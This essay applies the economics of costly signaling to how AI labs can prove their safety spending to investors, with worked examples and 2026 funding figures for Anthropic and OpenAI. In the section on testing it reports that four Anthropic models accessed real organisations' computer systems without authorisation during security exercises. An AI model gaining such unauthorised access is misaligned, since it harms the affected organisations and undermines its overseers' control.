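# How AI developers can show outside investors that they invest in safety

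## What investors can and cannot see of a lab's safety work

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, largely with other people's money. Its founders, managers and employees (the insiders) know roughly what the lab does to keep its models from causing harm, but the funds, business partners, lenders and shareholders who provide the money (the outside investors) mostly don't. Investors can see revenue, products and contracts for computing power, but they can't easily see whether anyone has looked for dangerous behaviour in a model, or how thoroughly.

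Economists call this asymmetric information, and since the 1970s they have learned a good deal about when the better-informed side can prove its claims to the other. They were studying used cars, insurance and company finance, so applying their results to AI labs takes some care. A lab would have to prove its safety investment, meaning the money, computing power and staff time it spends, and the delays it accepts, to lower the chance or severity of harm from its models.

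### Who pays for frontier AI

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, became the first stand-alone frontier lab to sell shares to the public. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion in a private sale to chip and cloud companies, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has postponed its own listing and still raises money privately. It closed a $122 billion round in March 2026, to which Amazon pledged $50 billion and the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank pledged $30 billion each, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*.

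Venture funds such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital still invest, but they are no longer the main source of money. Skye Jacobs, in *OpenAI lands record $110 billion investment backed by Nvidia, Amazon, and SoftBank*, reported that most of OpenAI's new money came from companies that do business with it, and that much of it would go back to them as payment for chips and data centres. Anthropic has similar ties. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Such a partner probably knows more than an ordinary shareholder about how many chips a lab uses, though not necessarily what the lab uses them for.

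Lenders seem to play a smaller part so far. Some of Anthropic's earlier money came as convertible notes, loans that the holder can swap for shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said around the time of the listing that he would like to use debt "at some point in the future".

### The parts of safety investment

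A lab's safety investment includes salaries, computing power and forgone sales, so no lab could report it on a single line of its accounts. Investors can see much more of some of these than of others.

An outsider can read a lab's safety papers, count job titles and notice when a well-known researcher leaves. Total headcount is easy to find for a listed company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator who writes as thezvi, gives about 5,300 for Anthropic in September 2026. It is harder to find out how those people divide their time. Someone who makes a model better at following instructions could sit in a product team or in an alignment team (alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as its makers intend). Moving her from the product team to the alignment team would add one to the reported safety staff without changing her work. Even a researcher who works only on safety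 lowers the risk only if the lab acts on what she finds.

Computing power, or compute, is Anthropic's largest expense, but investors can learn very little about safety from the figures. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the company's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, to estimate that serving customers took less than a third of this and that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. That $5.9 billion includes safety experiments, but Anthropic runs all its work from one pool of compute and doesn't disclose how it divides it, so investors can't tell whether safety got a fifth of the research compute or a fiftieth. Publishing the share would help a little, but a lab can use a lot of compute on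 an experiment that teaches it nothing.

Investors can see more of a lab's testing, since labs usually publish some account of a new model's dangerous capabilities when they release it. But a clean result may mean either that the model is harmless or that the testers didn't push it very hard. Money spent on tests also doesn't reliably improve safety. The Indian Express (2026) reported that four Anthropic models got into real organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security exercises in 2026. The company attributed this to a misconfigured outside test environment that had internet access, and then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests. An investor who looked only at spending would count the suspension as a cut in safety investment, though that might well be the wrong conclusion.

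Security mainly means keeping thieves away from the trained model, and a lab can't publish the details without helping the thieves. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes the broader point that the evidence that would convince an outsider may also reveal security measures, private data or trade secrets. To show how hard proof can be even for a narrower technology, he cites Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that cut their emissions during official tests but not on the road. Regulators in that case at least had a specific number to measure. Security work also overlaps heavily with what any company does to guard a valuable secret, so a lab can easily relabel it as safety work. And as long as nobody steals anything, investors can't tell whether the lab has good security or has just been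 lucky.

A delayed or cancelled release is the easiest part of a lab's safety work to see, because customers, rivals and journalists track release dates. It is also expensive, since the lab loses sales while it waits. But outsiders can't tell from a delay alone why it happened. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic put off the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The company also reports that customers want more compute than it has, and a lab short of compute might start a large training run late for reasons unrelated to safety. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but an investor who wanted to rule it out would have to see the internal planning. Even a delay made for safety reasons helps only if the lab uses the time to do useful work.

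Investors also can't easily judge a lab's safety work from the revenue it turns away. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and it expects that share to fall as enforcement improves. But the share could also fall because the company was looking less hard for violations.

### Training that is both product and safety

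Training that makes a model both safer and easier to sell is the hardest spending to classify. Customers don't want a model that ignores instructions, invents facts or deletes their files, so even a lab that cared only about revenue would spend heavily on training its models not to do these things.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that such a lab would spend $90 million on this kind of training, and that a lab which also cares about safety would spend $100 million. Each could report its full amount as safety investment without exactly lying, even though concern for safety accounts for only $10 million of the combined spending.

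An investor who wants to estimate the chance of an accident should use the full $100 million, whatever the motive behind it. Only the extra $10 million helps her guess how the lab will behave when safety and revenue conflict. Safety investment as defined above means the smaller figure, since the words "in order to" make motive part of the definition. But no outsider can observe that figure, because it depends on what the lab would have done if it hadn't cared about safety.

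### Why investors might care, and why they might not

Accidents cost owners money. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may discover some of a model's capabilities only after release, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company also says people could sue it over harm from its models. Regulators also create costs. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic, including on the safety and security of its products.

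Customers may be the bigger worry. Around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use, The Indian Express reports, and many of them can cut their spending by using Claude less. The company also has about $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). It owes much of that money whether or not it uses the capacity. A lab and its owners have good reason to fear a scandal when its costs are largely fixed and its customers can leave within a week.

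The case for investor indifference to safety is at least as easy to make. Safety work slows a lab down, and Anthropic concedes that stronger safeguards can delay its models and weaken its position against competitors. Much of the harm from a bad accident would fall on people who own no shares in the lab, while shareholders can't lose more than their stake. Thezvi points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds become equally worthless, so an investor choosing between two assets can ignore that outcome.

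Index funds buy shares by formula, so even strong evidence of careful safety work would not change what they buy. Khaleej Times cites an estimate from the analytics firm Intropic that by the end of 2026 such funds will account for up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered.

Investors therefore have a real interest in preventing mid-range accidents, which are bad enough to lose a lab its customers but not so bad that share prices stop mattering. It is less clear whether they act on this interest. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, Thezvi thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may believe that investors won't reward costly safety work, since a lab that expected a reward would advertise it. This is weak evidence, though, because lawyers write prospectuses and tend to avoid promises.

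### How much say investors have

At Anthropic, at least, outside investors can't give orders. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the general vote, a trust whose members have no financial stake picks most of the board, and the big business partners' shares mostly carry no votes. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), complained that ordinary shareholders will have to trust the seven founders to do the right thing.

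Investors do control whether they give a lab more money. OpenAI set out in the autumn of 2026 to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. After reassessing investor demand, it cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and it raised the first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Investors can therefore make a lab accept less money and a lower valuation, but their reported doubts in this case were about the cost of AI infrastructure, not about safety.

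Investors can also attach conditions to their money. Amazon pledged $50 billion to OpenAI in the March round, but $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that can match people at most kinds of work). Neither condition concerns safety, and the second gives OpenAI a reason to move faster.

A lab with enough cash can ignore all this for a while. According to figures quoted by thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its compute contracts are large enough to use up that money eventually.

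The best-known episode dates from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and no formal way to stop the dismissal. It offered to hire Altman and anyone who came with him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. Employees, many of whom had shares to protect, may have mattered more than investors, although people often cite the episode as an example of investor power. Both groups pressed for the same outcome, so nobody can say what either would have achieved alone.

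There is very little systematic evidence on how often investors change a particular safety decision at a lab. A reasonable guess is that they seldom do so directly, and that they influence labs mostly through the price they will pay for a share of the company. If so, it matters a great deal whether that price can depend on safety work that investors don't see.

### An example lab

A hypothetical lab will be worth $100 billion if it never has a serious accident, and nothing if it does. Without special safety work, the chance of an accident is 30%. The work cuts that chance to 10% and costs the insiders the equivalent of $8 billion in money, effort and delay. These figures count only what the owners stand to lose, not harm to anyone else.

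Investors who care only about the average outcome would value the lab at 0.9 × 100 = 90 if they knew the insiders had done the work, and at 0.7 × 100 = 70 if they knew they hadn't. The work adds 20 to the lab's value and costs 8, so insiders who meant to keep the whole company would do it without prompting and gain 12.

If the insiders sell the whole company to investors who can't look inside, the price can't depend on whether the safety work is done, so the insiders save 8 by skipping it. Investors expect this and offer 70. Economists call this a problem of hidden action, because the lab makes a choice that investors can't see. A hidden type, by contrast, is a fixed fact about the lab that investors can't see, such as how much its leaders care about safety. Investors can solve a problem of hidden type by finding out which kind of lab they are dealing with, but a problem of hidden action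 remains unless the insiders also still want to do the work once they have the money.

A signal is an observable action that is cheaper or more attractive for a lab that invests in safety than for one that doesn't. Announcing a deep commitment to safety is not a signal, because a careless lab can publish the same announcement at the same cost. When a signal works, it produces a separating outcome, in which careful labs take the action, careless labs don't, and investors pay 90 for a careful lab and 70 for a careless one.

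In a pooling outcome, all labs act alike, so investors learn nothing and every lab gets the same average price. If half the labs are careful, that price is 80. A careful lab that pays 8 for safety work is left with 72, while a careless lab keeps 80.

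## How a signal can reveal spending that nobody observes

A careful lab would pay to keep investors from valuing it like a careless one. Economists first studied job seekers to work out when such a payment convinces the other side.

### Spence's job applicants

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies employers who can't tell how productive an applicant is until some time after they hire her. They have to set her wage by what they can see, such as her education. In the paper's main example, each applicant in one group produces 1 for the employer, and each applicant in a second group produces 2. Anyone can buy education, which in this example teaches nothing useful for the job. An amount y of education costs a less productive applicant y, counting time and tedium as well as money, and costs a more productive applicant y/2.

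The employer starts by guessing that anyone whose education reaches some level y* produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and she sets wages to match. Applicants then buy either no education or exactly y*, because any other amount adds to their costs without raising their wage. Any applicant earns 1 without education. A less productive applicant who buys y* is left with 2 − y*, so she buys none if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant who buys y* is left with 2 − y*/2, so she buys it if y* is below 2. If y* is 1.5, for instance, all the more productive applicants buy that much education and the others buy none. When the employer later sees how much her new staff produce, she finds that she guessed right. Spence calls an outcome an equilibrium when experience keeps confirming the employer's beliefs in this way, or at least never contradicts them.

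Education works as a signal here only because it costs the productive applicants less. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would face the same wages and costs and make the same choice, however expensive the education was. Even a difference in cost isn't always enough. Spence imagines education that comes only in amounts of 1 or 3 units. Three units would cost a productive applicant 1.5 for a raise of 1, so she wouldn't buy them. One unit would cost the other applicants no more than the raise, so the employer couldn't rely on it to tell the two groups apart.

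Spence also found outcomes in which everyone buys education and the employer learns nothing from it. Suppose half the applicants are productive. The employer assumes that anyone with education is an average applicant, worth 1.5, and that anyone without it is unproductive, worth 1. Everyone then buys education as long as it costs less than the 0.5 it adds to their assumed worth.

Safety policies could become so common that investors learn nothing from them. Suppose that half of all labs are careful by nature, and that investors value a lab with a policy at 80, the average for all labs, and a lab without one at 70. A lab that sells 70% of itself gains 0.7 × 10 = 7 by publishing a policy. If the policy costs 4 to write and publicise, every lab will publish one, because the gain exceeds the cost whether or not the lab is careful.

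Education can be productive and still work as a signal of this kind. But Spence warns that if it is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will buy a lot of it and it may stop being a signal. Safety training that customers would want anyway is close to this case.

Labs can build a reputation for honesty more easily than Spence's job applicants, who look for work too rarely to do so. In his account, the cost of the signal takes the place of that reputation. The few frontier labs raise money repeatedly, so investors can hold past exaggerations against them. A lab's plain statements should therefore count for somewhat more than a stranger's, though probably not for much when a single funding round brings in tens of billions of dollars.

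### When the lab chooses what stays hidden

People in Spence's model don't choose how productive to be, but a lab chooses how much safety work to do, and it can make that choice with the sale of its shares in mind. *Signaling Private Choices* (In and Wright, 2018) studies signals about hidden choices of this kind, and its applications include company financing. The conference version, which has the same title (In and Wright, 2010), notes that it makes no sense at all to assume that nature decides some hidden features, such as how much a firm has invested.

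With no signal available, insiders who are certain to sell the whole company do no safety work, as in the example lab. In *Unobserved investment, endogenous quality, and trade* (Hermalin, 2013), the buyer can't see how much the seller has invested, gets no hint of it and can't verify it even after the purchase. But the seller still invests some of the time, and the two sides sometimes trade.

A seller who might end up keeping the asset has a reason to look after it. *Information control in the hold‐up problem* sets out this reasoning for a choice between two options. In the paper the buyer makes the hidden investment, but the reasoning carries over to the example lab, where the seller makes it. Suppose a single investor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for the whole company. The insiders would like cash, so they value the lab at 86 with the safety work and 66 without it, in each case 4 less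 than she does.

If the investor were sure that the insiders had done the work, she would offer 86, and they could skip the work and save 8. If she were sure that they hadn't, she would offer 66, and they would do better to do the work, turn her down and keep a lab worth 86 to them. Neither belief can last, so both sides have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the insiders do the work five times in six, and the investor offers 86 three times in five and 66 otherwise. The insiders then expect to end up with 78 whether or not they do the work. The sale falls through a third of the time, and only when the insiders have done the work.

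*Pre-Trade Private Investments* (Dilmé, 2019) solves a model like this for investments of any size. It finds that the buyer loses when she can't see the investment, and that the seller gains nothing from hiding it. In the example, the investor expects a profit of about 0.7, but she would make 4 from a careful lab if she could see inside it.

In Dilmé's model, competition between buyers eliminates all the gains from trade. If several investors bid for the example lab, they raise the low offer from 66 to 70. The insiders then do the work only 80% of the time, and the sale fails 40% of the time.

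Dilmé also considered a buyer who can see how much the seller has spent in total, but not on what. The seller invests more and ends up better off than under complete secrecy, while the buyer ends up worse off. Dilmé was writing about company assets, but the case resembles an AI lab that publishes a single figure for its safety budget. Publishing that figure might lead the lab to do more safety work and still leave investors worse off.

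Hermalin found that a buyer with bargaining power can take some of the value that the seller's investment created, which economists call holdup. This distorts how much the seller invests and leaves less for the two sides to share, although in many situations the seller invests more on average.

This should reassure investors in AI only slightly, because it depends on the insiders being able to refuse a poor offer and keep the company. A lab with cash reserves like Anthropic's could do that for a while, but a lab that needs money for this year's compute will sell shares at whatever price investors offer.

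### An audit that is cheaper for an honest lab

Suppose the insiders of the example lab need money and are certain to sell 70% of the lab, keeping 30%. Safety work raises the value of the whole lab by 20, so their stake gains 0.3 × 20 = 6. The work costs them 8, so they skip it. Investors expect this and value the lab at 70.

Suppose an auditor also examines the lab's safety work before the sale. The audit costs the insiders 4 if they have done the work, since they mostly just hand over records and answer questions. It costs them 15 if they haven't, because they have to invent test results, coach the staff and keep their account consistent. Both numbers are made up, and the gap might be much smaller in a real audit.

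Investors can see that a lab has passed an audit, but they can't see its safety work. They can use a test proposed by In and Wright to decide what to believe. The lab does the safety work first and goes through the audit afterwards. But since investors see only the audit, they would see the same thing if the lab committed to the audit first and then decided whether to do the work. In and Wright accept only solutions that still hold under this kind of reordering. An investor can therefore take the audit as given and ask which hidden choice would then suit the lab best.

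Once a lab has decided to get the audit, investors pay the same for its shares whether or not it does the safety work, because they base the price on the audit. Doing the work costs the insiders 8, but it raises the value of their own stake by 6 and cuts the cost of the audit from 15 to 4, so they gain 6 + 11 − 8 = 9 overall. Investors can therefore conclude that a lab with an audit has done the work, and they pay 0.7 × 90 = 63 for their shares.

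The table gives the insiders' result for each thing they could do, once investors have reached this conclusion.

| What the insiders do | Cash from selling 70% | Value of the 30% they keep | Cost of safety work | Cost of audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Safety work only | 49 | 27 | 8 | 0 | 68 |
| Safety work and audit | 63 | 27 | 8 | 4 | 78 |
| Audit only | 63 | 21 | 0 | 15 | 69 |

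The insiders do best with both, and they do the work even though nobody ever sees it.

Without such a test, the audit could fail as a signal for no good reason. Suppose investors believe that even an audited lab has skipped the work, so they pay no more for it than for an unaudited one. No lab then buys an audit, so nothing proves the investors wrong. Games of this kind usually have many such solutions, according to In and Wright. Their test rules out this solution because an audited lab that skipped the work would be throwing away 9.

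A safety policy that costs 4 whether or not the lab follows it fails the same test. With the policy in place, safety work still gains the insiders 6 and costs them 8, so they skip it. Investors pay as if there were no policy, so a lab that published one would end up with 66 instead of 70. In Spence's model, every lab might publish a policy because investors thought badly of any that didn't. That can't happen here, because a lab faces the same choice about safety work with or without a policy, so investors have no reason to value the two kinds of lab differently.

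The work costs 8 and adds 20 to the lab's value. Once there is an audit, the work is worth doing for the insiders if the gain on their own stake, plus the gap between what the audit costs a dishonest lab and an honest one, is more than 8. If they hold 30% of the shares, their stake gains 6, so the gap must be more than 2. The audit must also be worth buying, and an honest lab would pay up to 12 for one that proved it had done the work. A cheap audit can meet both conditions. For example, one that cost an honest lab 1 and a dishonest lab 4 would have a gap of 3 and leave the insiders with 81. The insiders could also keep more of the shares, which would make the first condition easier to meet.

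If investors could look inside the lab, the insiders would do the work, skip the audit and end up with 82. Because investors can't, the insiders have to prove they did something they would do anyway, and they end up with 4 less. For a broad class of these games, In and Wright show that the sender has to exaggerate its signals. They also show that a choice nobody sees can still have some of the effect of a commitment, since it affects which signals are worth sending.

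### Labs that can't change

The audit is less reliable if some labs are careless by nature and couldn't do good safety work even if it paid. Such a lab only compares the cost of faking, 15, with the extra money it would get for its shares. If investors take an audited lab to be worth 90, the extra money is 20 times the fraction of the company it sells. A lab that sells 70% would get an extra 14, so it doesn't fake. A lab that sells more than 75% would get more than 15, so it does.

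Not every careless lab would then imitate the careful ones. Suppose that insiders sell the whole company and that half of all labs are careful. As careless labs buy audits, the price of an audited lab falls from 90. Once it reaches 85, the remaining careless labs would gain nothing by buying an audit. By then a third of the careless labs have passed the audit, and one audited lab in four is careless. Investors still learn something from the audit, but a careful lab sells for 5 less than it is worth.

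A lab that can choose whether to be careful behaves differently, even if it sells everything. Faking the audit would leave it with 90 − 15 = 75, while doing the work and passing honestly would leave it with 78. It does the work because that is the cheapest way to pass. The same audit can therefore be completely reliable among labs that could become careful if it were profitable, but only partly reliable among labs that couldn't.

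Real labs are probably somewhere in between. A lab can move money and computing power to safety within a few months, but it can't quickly build an experienced research team or change what its leaders care about. If the work cost such a lab 20 instead of 8, the lab would lose 3 by doing it, even with the audit in place. An investor would have to treat the lab as one that can't change, at least for this round of funding.

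A careful lab can also become careless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this as the "type shift problem". The paper is about how the United States could convince rival states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the standard models, each side's character stays fixed, but in practice leaders can be replaced or change their minds. The paper proves that a signal that would be believable if characters were fixed can fail if they might change. Control of a company can change faster than control of a government. An audit of OpenAI from the week before its board dismissed Altman would have given investors little information about who would be making the safety decisions a few days later.

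### Four ways to make a signal costly

Researchers in international relations have studied a similar problem for decades, because governments also have to convince others of intentions that nobody can see. They sort signals by whether and when the sender gives something up. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds to the two already recognised. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI and includes a case study of companies that develop and release large language models. In every category, whether a signal works still depends on whether doing the safety work would let the lab give up less or gain more.

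Tying hands means making a promise that would harm the lab if broken. CSET's examples include public commitments to test AI models. Only a lab that intends to break its promise risks a scandal, and the risk depends on someone finding out. The example lab's insiders need an extra 2 to make the work worthwhile. If they would lose 10 once a broken promise came out, they would do the work only if the chance of discovery were above one in five. Few outsiders can see enough of a lab's internal work to be confident that the chance is that high.

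Sunk costs are costs that the sender can't avoid or get back, such as money spent on large testing facilities. On its own, a sunk cost is like the policy that costs 4 either way, and investors should ignore it. But a testing facility may also make later safety work cheaper. Suppose a facility costs 5 and cuts the cost of the remaining work from 8 to 5. The insiders' 30% stake gains 6 from the work, so they wouldn't do it for 8 but will for 5, and investors who see the facility can work this out. The insiders end up with 90 − 5 − 5 = 80. A facility that cost the same but didn't make the work cheaper shouldn't persuade investors.

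With installment costs, the sender commits to paying over time. CSET mentions continuing verification of AI systems and tools that track how data centres use their chips. Regular payments suit a lab whose leaders or priorities may change, because a new audit each year gives investors new evidence. They are a weaker signal at the time of sale, when most of the cost is still to come. Insiders who have already received the money may stop paying unless something forces them to continue.

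Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can earn them back later by how it acts. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can follow more easily. A deposit is a simpler example. Suppose the insiders give 12 to a third party, who returns it unless the lab has a serious accident. They expect to lose 1.2 (10%) if they do the safety work and 3.6 (30%) if they don't. The difference of 2.4 is just enough to make the work worthwhile. The scheme needs no auditor, but the insiders must have 12 to spare, and everyone must agree on what counts as a serious accident.

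Quek tested the four kinds in experiments. All four made the sender more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did when costs were low. This is mildly encouraging for deposits and similar schemes, but the experiments concerned signals between states, and professional investors may interpret a lab's signals differently.

Patell and Guest also describe a "power shift problem", which applies to all four kinds. A cost that seems large today may look trivial to someone who expects to become far more powerful. A lab's growth could have the same effect. Suppose the example lab becomes ten times as valuable, so that the safety work costs 80 and adds 200 to the company's value, while the audit costs the same as before. The insiders' 30% stake gains 60 from the work, which is 20 less than the work costs. The saving of 11 on the audit no longer covers that gap, so the audit stops working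 as a signal.

### What investors have to know

So far the investors have known what everything costs. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) asks a more basic question, which is how an AI developer's action comes to mean anything to other people. Rosenstock uses "beneficence signalling" for all the ways developers can express that their technology, and the way they make it, are good for society. A statement of ethical commitment becomes a signal only if the developers who make such statements also reliably behave as they say.

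Rosenstock is interested in both how hard a signal is to fake and what happens to it once people know it brings rewards. Labs that earn more by passing an audit will look for cheaper ways to pass, and consultants will probably offer to help. Suppose the cost of faking the example audit falls from 15 to 5 and investors don't notice. An honest lab still ends up with 78, but one that fakes the audit gets 63 + 21 − 5 = 79. The insiders therefore skip the work, and the investors pay 63 for shares worth 49.

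The opposite mistake can last even longer. If investors think that faking costs 5 when it costs 15, they won't pay extra for an audited lab. No lab will then buy an audit, so investors will never see the evidence that would correct them. Spence described the same problem in the job market, where an employer can keep a false belief about a level of education because no applicant chooses it.

Even when labs send signals, investors learn slowly whether they were right to believe them. Spence's employer hires many people and sees how each performs. Investors in frontier AI have only a few labs to watch, and a careless lab may look fine for a long time. In the example, 70% of careless labs never have a serious accident. An investor who gives a lab a 50% chance of being careful should raise that to only 56% if it never has one. If it does have an accident, she should be 75% sure it was careless,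 but by then she has lost her money.

Spence also points out that a signal can be informative about one ability but not another, because its cost may depend on only one of them. A lab with excellent protection against theft would need to spend little to pass a security audit, and investors who saw it pass could reasonably conclude that its model is hard to steal. But they would learn very little about whether the model might deceive its users.

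### What investors have to want

Investors may not pay for a signal even if they understand it perfectly. Suppose that a different kind of safety work also costs the example lab 8 but adds only 10 to its value instead of 20, because most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. The audit would be just as convincing, because with an audit in place the insiders would gain 3 on their stake and save 11, so they would still do the work. But the work and the audit together cost 12 and raise the lab's value by only 10. The insiders would choose to do neither, because they would end up with 70 instead of the 68 they would have if they did both.

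A lab's signal also reaches several audiences at once. Rosenstock lists workers, competitors, consumers and regulators, who may each interpret it differently, and notes that signals expensive enough to be credible may be incompatible with competing successfully. CSET likewise warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other industries and countries. Publishing alarming test results might reassure an investor that a lab tests honestly but scare away a customer. If the customer's business is worth more to the lab than the investor's confidence, the lab will keep the results to itself.

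The difficulty is greatest for work that prevents only external harm, meaning harm to people other than the lab and its investors. Such work adds nothing to the value of the shares, so investors who care only about returns would still pay 70 even if an auditor proved that the example lab had done it. The insiders would do it only if they cared enough about those other people to bear the full cost of 8 themselves.

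## Financing choices as signals

Outsiders can see how a lab raises money much more easily than how it spends it, so they may be able to infer from its financing whether it invests in safety. The insiders of the example lab needed an audit because they were keeping only 30% of the shares. If they had kept more, their own stake could have been reason enough to do the safety work, and investors could have inferred this without an auditor.

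### How much the insiders keep

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling consider a manager who owns a whole company and then sells part of it. While she owns everything, a dollar wasted on a grander office costs her a dollar. After she sells 70%, it costs her 30 cents, so she wastes more. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares, so she bears the cost of the expected waste herself. She would be better off if she could convince them that she won't waste the money.

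The insiders of the example lab have a similar problem with safety work. If they keep a share s of the company, the work adds 20 × s to the value of their stake and costs them 8, so they do it only if s is at least 40%. Investors can work this out too, so they value the lab at 90 as long as the insiders keep at least 40%. The insiders can therefore raise at most 0.6 × 90 = 54 while investors still believe they will do the work.

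Now suppose the lab needs 60 for essential compute. At a valuation of 90, it would have to sell 67%. The insiders' remaining 33% would be too small a stake to make the safety work worthwhile, so investors won't pay that price. At a valuation of 70, the lab has to sell 86%, which leaves the insiders with a stake worth 10, and nobody does the safety work. The audit described earlier would solve this problem by letting the insiders sell 67% at the higher valuation. They would keep a stake worth 30, or 18 after paying for the safety work and the audit.

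Hayne Leland and David Pyle's *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (1977) treats retention, the share of a project that insiders keep, as a signal of the project's hidden quality. In the model, an entrepreneur knows how good her project is and investors don't. She dislikes risk, so she would rather sell most of the project and spread her money across other investments. Keeping a large share is a burden to her, and a heavier one if the project is bad, because she could have sold those shares for more than they are worth. Investors therefore pay a higher price per share to an entrepreneur who keeps more.

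Suppose that labs are careful or careless by nature, and that insiders discount the expected worth of any shares they must keep by 10% because of the risk. (This calculation leaves out the 8 for safety work, since a careful lab spends it anyway.) A careless lab that passed as careful could sell shares at a company valuation of 90, but it would value the shares it kept as if the company were worth only 63. Keeping a share s would therefore lose it 27 × s, while being valued at 90 instead of 70 would gain it 20. It stops pretending once s reaches 74%. A careful lab loses only 9 × s, so it can afford to keep that much, but it can then raise only 23. In this example, a lab can raise 54 if investors think it is free to choose safety, and less than half of that if they think its character is fixed.

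### When the company pays for the safety work

Labs mostly pay for safety out of company funds. If the example lab pays the cost of 8 itself, it is worth 82 with the safety work and 70 without it, so the insiders gain their share of the extra 12, however small that share is. The 40% threshold applies only when the insiders bear the whole cost personally. Real insiders do bear a few burdens personally, such as lost bonuses or a quarrel with an important partner.

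The trouble comes from insiders who plan to sell soon. Suppose the lab has 8 to spend on either safety or a sales campaign. Spending it on safety adds 20 to the lab's true value, but buyers of its shares can't see this. The campaign adds only 10, but it shows up in next year's revenue and so in the share price. Insiders who will hold their shares to the end prefer safety, while those who will sell everything next year prefer the campaign. An insider who will sell exactly half of her shares next year does equally well either way, whether she owns 1% of the company or 50%.

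Investors should therefore care about how long insiders have to hold their shares as well as how many they hold. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after a company lists on the stock market. If the expected loss of 20 in the example is spread evenly over five years, insiders who sell everything after a one-year lock-up gain 4 from the safety work and 10 from the sales campaign. They would choose safety only if the lock-up lasted more than two and a half years.

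### What Anthropic's insiders kept and sold

Anthropic's November 2026 offering first raised $81.3 billion, and the banks that managed it then used their option to buy 147 million more shares. That brought the total investors paid to $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Together with the $26 billion private sale, the new shares amount to about 8% of Anthropic, counting shares it may still have to issue.

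Anthropic could raise so much money by selling a small part of the company mostly because it had grown so fast. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) traces the price from $5.61 a share in March 2025 to $58.90 in May 2026, and the offering price was $83. At the March 2025 price, the same new shares would have raised about $8 billion. Any lab whose revenue grew this fast could have raised a large sum while selling a small stake, even if it was careless about safety.

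The founders sold some of their own shares too. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO* reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million. Dario still has roughly 239 million, including shares held in trusts and stock awards, so he sold 1.4% of his holding.

The Amodeis probably decided on a round sum of cash, since 3,378,378 shares at $74, the middle of Anthropic's advertised price range, come to almost exactly $250 million. That looks more like ordinary personal finance than a judgement about the company's prospects. Both had also sold shares at $25.91 in April 2026, in a sale that Anthropic organised, when anyone trading on secret knowledge of how well the company would do would have waited.

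Dario Amodei's remaining stake is about 1.3% of the company, far below the 40% in the example. But the 40% came from an invented personal cost equal to 8% of the value of an accident-free lab, and no real founder is likely to face a cost that large. His stake was worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. If safety work cut the chance of a total loss by 20 percentage points, as in the example, that work would be worth about $4 billion to him, and it's hard to think of a personal cost that would exceed this. The same stake also gives him a strong reason to want growth, so investors can't tell from its size whether he would choose safety or growth if the two conflicted.

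A careless founder would probably have kept most of his shares as well. He might expect the price to rise, or want to put off paying capital gains tax. He would also know that investors get worried when founders sell heavily. Keeping the shares therefore doesn't distinguish him from a careful founder, although selling most of them would have been a bad sign.

The lock-ups are a little more informative. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the schedule from the prospectus. The founders generally can't sell again until the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results or 365 days pass, whichever comes first. However, they may transfer up to 29% of their locked shares after about six months. The usual lock-up is 180 days. A year is long enough for several new models to come out and for some of their faults to show, but it is much shorter than the two and a half years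 in the example.

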